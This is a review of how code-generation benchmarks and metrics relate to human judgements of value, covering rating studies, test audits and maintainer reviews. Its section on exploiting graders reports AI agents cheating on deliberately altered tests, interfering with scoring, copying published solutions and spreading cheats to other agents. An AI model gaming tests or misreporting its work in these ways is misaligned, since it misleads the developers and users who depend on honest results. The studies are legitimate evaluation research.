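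The correlation of 0.94 between effort and value also looks too high. When two people rated the same code, their ratings differed by an average of 0.89 points on a five-point scale, but the value and effort ratings came from the same person, one after the other. A general impression of the code probably influenced both answers and explains part of the correlation. Participants rated accuracy first, before they knew which program was the model's, and this alone might explain why accuracy had a lower correlation with value. The data support the claim that effort matters, but they are weak evidence that it matters more than accuracy.

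Random disagreement between raters, by contrast, lowers every offline metric's correlation with the ratings, so passing tests may track value somewhat better than the 0.62 correlation suggests.

The problems were also short, with all the code in a single function. Dibia and colleagues first tried using functions from GitHub, but the models reproduced some solutions word for word, apparently from their training data, and even expert raters lacked the context to judge many of them. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and nearly three-quarters of the rated answers failed their tests. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, so their remaining failures may be harder to repair.

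### Metrics that never run the code

Many programming tasks come without tests, so researchers have also looked for metrics that agree with programmers without running the code. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six text-based metrics with human grades. Its main dataset, CoNaLa, consists of Stack Overflow questions that usually have one-line answers in Python. Sixteen people graded answers from five models on a scale from 0 to 4, and each answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The scale was partly based on the effort an answer would save or require. A 3 meant that the answer needed a slight change, and a 1 meant that writing the solution from scratch would be easier.

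BLEU did not reflect a large difference in quality between Codex and an older model. Their BLEU scores were 33.0 and 33.1, while the graders' scores, converted to a 100-point scale, were 59.9 and 40.1. ChrF, a metric that compares short runs of characters, scored Codex ten points higher than the older model.

To study smaller differences, Evtikhiev and colleagues created artificial models by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They then checked whether each metric's scores and the graders' ratings led to the same conclusion about which model in a pair was better, if either. The conclusions differed on 18% of pairs for BLEU and 8% for ChrF. CodeBLEU and RUBY, which take the structure of code into account, were close to BLEU, at 17% and 19%. The researchers concluded that a lead of less than five points on CoNaLa, on any of the six metrics, is not reliable evidence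 of a better model.

They also point out a problem with averaging. If one model's answers all score 50, and half of another's score 100 and the other half 0, both models average 50. Many users would prefer the second, since an answer that scores 50 on BLEU may be no help. The same objection applies to the partial credit in Dibia and colleagues' combined metric.

But Evtikhiev and colleagues agree that some failing code can be more valuable than other failing code. In one of their examples, the task is to remove the None values (Python's marker for a missing value) from a dictionary. One answer filters the dictionary but also drops zeros and empty strings, and another only lists the dictionary's values. Both would fail a thorough test, but the first is much closer to a solution.

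Later metrics use trained models to compare meaning instead of spelling. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, use a model trained on code to convert each token into a list of numbers that reflects its role in context. The metric matches each token in the generated code with the most similar token in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the average similarities. It can therefore rate two loops as similar if they do the same job but look different. Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, use no reference and instead train a model to give a task description and a piece of code similar numbers if the code does the task well. For the CoNaLa experiment, they trained it on some of the human grades and tested it on the rest.

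*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) also tested edit similarity, using Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes. Eleven experts rated traffic simulations that five models had programmed in Scenic. The table gives the correlations between metrics and human ratings of individual answers in all four sets of results.

| Source | What people rated | Pearson correlation with the ratings |
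|---|---|---|
| Dibia and colleagues | Usefulness of HumanEval answers | BLEU 0.36, edit similarity 0.48, passing tests about 0.62, combined 0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Helpfulness of CoNaLa answers | BLEU 0.60, ChrF 0.64, CodeBERTScore 0.67 |
| Ghoummaid and colleagues | The same CoNaLa grades, on held-out answers | BLEU 0.29, ChrF 0.63, CodeBERTScore 0.66, MATCH 0.74 |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | Quality of Scenic simulations | BLEU 0.25, edit similarity 0.26, ChrF 0.34 |

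BLEU's correlation with the CoNaLa grades is 0.60 in one paper and 0.29 in another. These results evidently depend a lot on the details of the set-up, so small differences between papers mean little. Within the MATCH paper, MATCH did better than CodeBERTScore, but it had learned from the same graders' marks. The two were about equal on another measure, which considers only how answers rank.

The CoNaLa results also can't show whether learned metrics track value better than tests do, because neither comparison includes test results for the same answers. A metric trained on human grades may agree with graders on existing answers but stop agreeing once developers train a model to score well on it. Such a metric is much like the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied, whose scores kept rising after real quality had started to fall.

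### One answer or a whole model

The correlations in the table are for individual answers, whereas a leaderboard compares models. Bauerfeind and colleagues measured correlations at both levels. Edit similarity had a correlation of only 0.26 with the experts' ratings of individual files, but 0.85 with their overall ratings of the five models. Averaging over many files cancels much of the random error, and the models differed widely in quality. A metric can therefore help narrow down a list of models even if it is almost useless for judging a particular program.

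Bauerfeind and colleagues propose a metric called EDIT-COMP, which combines edit similarity with the share of files that compile. Its ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.9 with the experts' ranking, against 0.8 for edit similarity alone. The higher figure is fragile because, with only five models and no ties, 0.9 means that one pair of adjacent models is in the wrong order, and 0.8 means that two pairs are. When the researchers applied EDIT-COMP to more models, it ranked the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder above Claude Sonnet 4, which contradicted the experts.

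### Whole projects

Newer rating studies cover larger pieces of work. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models each build a complete program that reconstructs a family tree of species from their DNA. They fixed errors that stopped the programs from running, ran seven tests on each, and asked developers to review one program per model. Of the ten developers who replied, six said they would choose to work on Claude Opus 4's program, which had passed two tests, and four chose DeepSeek-V3's, which had passed five. Nobody chose GPT-4.1's program, which had passed four. Reviewers complained about that program's chaotic structure, poor comments and settings written directly into the code.

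A study with ten volunteers and one program per model is too small to show that programmers generally prefer readable code to correct code. The reviewers also judged the programs by reading them, and someone who needed correct results from Claude's program might have changed their mind. Still, the result fits Dibia and colleagues' finding that programmers can value faulty code if they expect it to save them effort. An automatic quality checker didn't help predict the choice, because it gave every program the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability.

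Raters may also disagree too much to provide a reliable standard. For *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build whole projects, three graduate students scored 200 generated projects from 0 to 100. Their average scores correlated with an automatic critic's at 0.47 for design quality and slightly under 0.4 for two kinds of similarity to the intended project. But the students' agreement with one another was only 0.22 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch came from errors by the critic.

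### Changes to existing code

Coding agents now often edit a project directly and submit a finished change. This is a serious problem for edit similarity, because most of the file stays the same. *Excision Score* (2025) reports that in CanItEdit, a set of requested code changes, the reference solution differs from the original code by about 21% on average. A model that returned the original code unchanged would therefore have an average edit similarity of about 0.79, and would get most of the credit for a correct answer under the combined metric. To address this, *Excision Score* removes the text that the original, reference and generated versions share, then compares the rest.

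Measuring distance from the existing code works better, at least for small repairs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 correct Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair. They measured how much more of the function a model changed than this repair required. In one case, correcting a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both repairs passed the same five tests.

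Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing where they came from. In cases with a clear result, the majority chose the repair with less unnecessary editing as easier to review 94.8% of the time and as more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. These results are far stronger than those for edit similarity in the earlier studies, but the task was easier. All the repairs worked, the functions were short, and the developers were judging the size and clarity of a change, not its overall value. Unnecessary editing is also harder to measure outside a benchmark, where nobody knows the smallest repair in advance.

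The importance of effort is the finding from Dibia and colleagues that applies best to this kind of work. Their finding that passing code is almost always valuable applies least well, because passing repairs can differ greatly in how hard they are to review, and studies of project maintainers have found that whole changes are less valuable than their test results suggest. Failing code can presumably still be useful, but only to someone who can find the fault, which is harder in a change that covers several files than in a five-line function.

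*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, asks developers to rate only runs that completed their task. Its five-point satisfaction scale covers more kinds of effort than typing: how easy the code is to maintain, how long the run took and how many corrections the output needs. Developers also say whether they would accept the output as it is.

Among 20 developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), the most common way to fix faulty code was to describe the problem and ask the model to try again until the result was satisfactory. For these developers, the number of characters that must change is a poor measure of effort. A fault they can describe in one sentence may take little effort to fix even if the model rewrites 300 lines, while a wrong "<" that nobody notices for a week can cause a lot of work.

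## Audits: faulty tests, leaked answers and exploited graders

The rating studies assumed that code is correct if it passes the tests and incorrect if it fails. Audits of the main benchmarks have found many exceptions to both assumptions. Some result from poor tests, which would mislead people even if nobody were trying to raise a score. Others occur when a model passes without doing the work.

If every test of the digit counter uses a positive number, the version that miscounts −12 passes. If a test requires a helper function called count_parity, which the request never mentioned, a correct program without one fails. If the tests include decimals but the request mentions only whole numbers, a program that does what the user asked may fail. A model trained on the solution can pass without working it out. Weak tests and leaked answers raise scores, while over-strict tests and incomplete requests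 lower them.

### Tests that accept wrong code

HumanEval originally had an average of only 9.6 tests per problem, and most were simple. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds more. ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggested about 30 inputs, including awkward ones. A program then varied these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A corrected reference solution supplied the expected answer for each new input. This raised the average to 764 tests per problem.

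Almost all of the 26 models tested scored lower on the extended tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order, but it still passed all the original tests. ChatGPT had also tied with the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beaten another, Phind-CodeLlama, on the original tests, but both beat it on the extended ones.

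The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 tests per problem that together caught most of the errors, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on these. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and the original tests didn't expose the mistake.

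SWE-bench's tests can also be too weak. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the 30 highest-scoring submissions. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

### Tests that reject correct code

Over-strict tests are harder to find than weak ones. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, one wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. Somebody has to compare the failing patch with a description written in ordinary language, so most of the early evidence came from expert reviews.

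In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for behaviour that the description left out in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

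One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name causes an import error before any test can run. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three bugs although its description covers only one.

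The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that OpenAI selected for being hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer over-strict tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but they may well have weak tests, which a review of hard tasks is likely to miss. Even so, 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which was based partly on the original screening.

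A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its review was 80.9%. Near that level, further gains may come as much from guessing unstated details as from better programming.

Aggarwal and Hu checked the whole benchmark for over-strict tests, which fail some reasonable correct fixes. Two language models from different companies read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both judged its tests over-strict. On tasks whose tests were already known to be over-strict or not, this method caught 89% of the over-strict cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the rest.

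This gap could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To find out, the researchers had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more code through, so as a control they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct. But 61% is an upper limit, because some loosened tests also accept wrong answers, and the model that edited the tests was also one of the two judges.

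If all those patches were correct, the median top submission would gain 45 tasks. Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. The top 30 submissions solved about 370 tasks each on average, so losing 20% of their passes would lower each score by about 75 tasks. These figures are rough, and the stronger tests may be too strict in places, but the two large errors seem to partly cancel out in the average score. The ranking is less reliable, since either correction alone would change the position of nearly every submission.

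### The dispute over SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked this. In another task, correct code would fail because the tests came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" mistakenly did the same as "is one of". A commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

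OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark. They could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

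The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. Overly strict tests were only part of the problem. The best score was 80.3%, higher than the share of tasks OpenAI considered sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. It may have done so because the tests were weak, because it guessed correctly, or because it had already been exposed to the answers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

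The start-up Datacurve had audited Pro in May, when it launched a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model set-ups three times on each task, and used a language model to judge whether the resulting code worked. Pro's graders accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had a commercial interest in this result, and no human checked the verdicts, but other audits also found both kinds of error. VentureBeat adds the two rates to get an overall error rate of about a third, which is valid only if both are shares of all runs. Datacurve calls them false positives and false negatives, and those rates normally have different denominators.

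According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch and grades what a program does, not how its code is written. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026. The change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) responded in October with a revised benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They report that they repaired 391 of the original tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the benchmark. In about half of these tasks the main problem was the grading set-up, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary and could run out of memory, so the 66% is not the share of tasks with unfair tests. The tests had unstated requirements in 141 tasks and were inadequate in 34.

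Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They generally corrected the task descriptions and left the tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then wrote a solution from the new description, and the correction was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. Two set-ups followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The new description includes an instruction to remove ".app".

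On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system scored 99.4%. Dan and colleagues conclude that small score differences among the top systems no longer reflect differences in ability. The corrections made the benchmark fairer, but they also added to its already detailed specifications, so even a near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well a system handles ordinary requests.

The audits examined different groups of tasks and counted different faults, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

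| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks out of 500 | At least 59.4% of those faulty, or 16.4% of the benchmark |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 23% over-strict |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% of the benchmark broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | 35% over-strict |
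| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 66% repaired or removed, for any reason |

### Answers remembered or copied

A sound test can still mislead if the model was trained on the answer. Many companies train their models on the public projects behind SWE-bench Verified. For its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, every model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description. OpenAI doesn't say how many, so the audit shows that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark but not how much this raised their scores.

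More direct evidence that memory helped comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the version of Django that introduced it. Over-strict tests favor a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can reproduce details missing from the description.

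Older benchmarks had the same problem. Ganhotra cites 2024 research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. It found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Problems similar to the training data also tend to be easy, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The companies know about the risk, and Ganhotra points out that they mention memorisation in notes to the benchmark scores in their launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

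Some agents found the published solution during the test. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve attributed about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes on Pro to copying the published solution, and that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes.

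Blocking the network prevents copying, but it doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public solutions in V2 are older than the models they tested, so even the 99.4% may include some remembered answers.

### Exploiting the grader

Reward hacking, or satisfying the grader without doing the task, is hard to measure because a successful cheat looks like any other pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. If the correct answer is 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. A program that follows the task description will fail the altered test, so every pass indicates cheating.

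GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one test was altered so that no honest solution could pass, although its instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests. On short programming-contest problems, the rate was 2.9%. These figures don't show how often models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, because the tasks were impossible to pass honestly and the agents could see the tests and submit up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as SWE-bench normally does, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But agents also did worse on the unaltered tasks, since they legitimately use tests to find their mistakes.

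Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report any faulty test. Under the strict instructions, o3's rate was still 33%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting the agent end the run by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

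Models have also cheated in evaluations that weren't designed to provoke it. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR found that o3 and other leading models cheated on a set of AI research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways, including by interfering with the scoring.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used problems from ImpossibleBench to study agents that can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. All the agents had instructions not to cheat. Of those working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among agents that saw only honest work.

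One sentence in the instructions, explaining that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, was enough to cause cheating even without an example to copy. Agents working alone who saw this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams who saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. This is close to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, since the tests became a worse measure of correct code once agents knew that passing them decided acceptance.

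In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat may signal to other agents that cheating is allowed and show them how to pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the highest cheating rates do not apply to ordinary programming.

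### Test faults and Goodhart effects

Most of the faulty tests have validity gaps. The pylint test would reject a good fix even if no company advertised its SWE-bench score. Faulty tests also seem to explain the EvalPlus results. Under the extended tests, the older 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model lost 18.5% of its score, while GPT-4 lost about 14%. If companies had caused the drop by optimising for HumanEval, newer models would probably have lost more than older ones.

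Such faults matter more as models improve. When a model fails half of all tasks, most of the failures are probably its own errors, but when it fails one in ten, faulty tasks may account for most of the failures. The benchmark then separates good models less well, as with the compilation check that Cieślak and Łubiński analysed.

A faulty test can also cause a Goodhart effect if developers train models on it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used for training, and confirmed by running the code that the tests for 1,091 of them (48%) rejected a correct alternative fix. Training on these tasks can penalise working solutions and reward guesses about what the original programmer did. These grading errors consistently favour one way of writing the fix, unlike random errors.

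Remembered answers are harder to classify, because the audits show that models had seen the answers but not why those answers were in the training data. Public code enters training data whether or not anyone wants a higher benchmark score, and a score that rises for this reason is misleading but not strictly a Goodhart effect. If a company chose training data because it resembled the benchmark, the rise would be a Goodhart effect, through the adversarial mechanism.

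The evidence for a Goodhart effect is strongest for copying and cheating. Blocking access to solutions turned passes into failures on the same tasks, and adding a sentence about how to earn acceptance made cheating far more common. Faulty tests alone can't explain either change.

Nobody has worked out how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro came from each cause. Copying is unlikely to explain most of it, because the best systems solved nearly all the V2 tasks with the network blocked. Better programming probably explains a large part. But V2 has clearer descriptions and fewer faulty tasks, and its scores can't rule out that the systems had memorized answers.

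### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone publishing a score would have to report how people reviewed the benchmark, what the reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require and how leaks were handled. They would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks too, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on that test without disclosing what was in it.

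Aggarwal and Hu could measure the accuracy of their method partly because OpenAI had released its reviewers' judgements from 2024. But OpenAI didn't release task-by-task labels from either of its 2026 audits, so other researchers can't recalculate scores to exclude the tasks it considered broken.

But SWE-bench Verified already had much of what an audit trail would contain, including its reviewers' public judgements, and the later audit still found at least 82 faulty tasks. Newer benchmarks have faults too. *Veritas* (2026) audited 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, and found that 6 accepted corrupted output. Benchmark makers would therefore have to repeat their audits as models improve, which is expensive. Publishing the hidden requirements also gives future models more to memorise.

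The second score, which leaves out the doubtful tasks, is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. If two models change places when those tasks are removed, a buyer should not rely on the original ranking. The comparison is useful even when auditors disagree about how many tasks are broken. Outsiders still can't see what a model trained on, so any check for remembered answers depends heavily on the model's developer. An audit of the tests can establish only that passing code works, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

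## Expert review: whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Maintainers have to look after the code they merge for as long as the project lasts, so they want more from it than passing tests. Most would reject the sixty-line digit counter. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers rejected most of the changes by AI agents that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes, so the rejection rate for AI code has to be compared with that baseline.

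### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers judged their reviews high-quality.

The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models had written the code during Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. For its main results, METR used the 265 pull requests that passed the tests and assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every one that failed. It used the other 31 to check that assumption.

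Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project in its historical state. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated from 0 to 100% how far it had progressed towards something they would merge. They saw several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

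Projects normally run automatic checks of style and function on each pull request, but these don't work on an old copy of a project. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader built from tests, and asked them to do their best without the checks. It also asked them to ignore any requirement that contributors supply tests, which made the review more lenient.

### The human baseline

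A rejection rate means little without knowing how often the same reviewers reject good code. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as the rate that acceptable code can expect, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of changes accepted / 0.68

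If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

On average, the five models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's sample sizes imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 21%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 37% of the changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written changes. Dividing 37 by 68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 55% for passing changes. The adjusted rejection rate is therefore a little under half, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

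Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if maintainers reject 32% of acceptable changes at random and never accept a bad one. Suppose they also let through 10% of the bad ones, and write t for the true share of acceptable changes. A raw acceptance rate of 34% then means

0.34 = 0.68t + 0.10(1 − t)

which gives a t of about 0.41, so the simple division would flatter the model by nine points. But the adjustment could also be too harsh. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some human fixes as code their projects already contained. If that made them more willing to accept those fixes, the baseline is too high.

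The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on 47 changes. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error margins. Across that range, the average gap would be 18 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 37%, so it is almost certainly real.

A bigger worry is the assumption that every change that failed the tests deserved rejection. Project tests can be too strict because, as OpenAI points out, they were written to check one specific change, not every valid solution. Maintainers looked at 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. METR didn't choose these changes at random, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified suggest the true rate is higher. But even if maintainers would have accepted a tenth of all failing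 changes, average adjusted acceptance would rise by only six or seven points, leaving most of the gap.

### Why maintainers rejected passing code

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was code quality, which covers code that is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke other code in the project. The most serious was a failure of core function, meaning that the change had bugs or didn't resolve the issue. Rejections for core function are further evidence of the weak tests that the audits found.

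Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted more of its work, but they also found more cases where its code passed without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no gain in acceptance. On many issues where the earlier model's code had failed the tests, Opus 4's code fell short only on quality. This is progress, because untidy working code usually takes less repair than code that doesn't work, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than Opus 4 on the tests, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

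METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them. The difference also shows in METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests, on 95 issues | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
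|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons differ much more than the acceptance rates, but METR warns against reading them too precisely. Most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which the success rate is 50%. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

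Many of the quality problems may be easy to fix. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the remaining problems, and it does not claim that the models can't pass review. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes about half of the passing solutions as code that "would never get merged", which goes further than the study does, because a maintainer who requests changes often expects a second version.

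### Whether the gap is growing

The gap between test scores and acceptance is a validity gap, but if it widened with newer models, it might also point to a Goodhart effect. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

METR considers the evidence for a widening gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance weak. The trend depends heavily on which models are in the sample. When METR kept only models that led the benchmark on release, which excludes GPT-5, the estimated rate of widening fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed by 12.1 points a year, though this estimate is also noisy.

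A Goodhart effect would appear as a fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept. Even a solid trend of this size in the gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance would not show one, because the gap can widen while that share stays constant. Suppose adjusted acceptance were always 55% of the test score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on about 32% of issues, which would give a gap of 14 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on about 66%, which would give a gap of 30. The models came out 15 months apart, so the gap would grow by about 12 points a year, faster than METR measured.

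### Small fixes and large changes

METR had done a smaller review in 2025, with 18 tasks and one model. Its own staff reviewed the code, knowing that an AI had written it, and there was no human baseline. The later study is better on all these points, but its tasks are much easier. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier review. METR says the results are not strictly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much models improved.

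A reviewer can find many more things to object to in a 500-line change than in a 17-line one, so the gap may well be wider for larger changes. But the newest model in the 2026 study came out in September 2025, and later models may write tidier code.

### Hand-graded work outside the code project

Epoch AI has tested newer models by giving them its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

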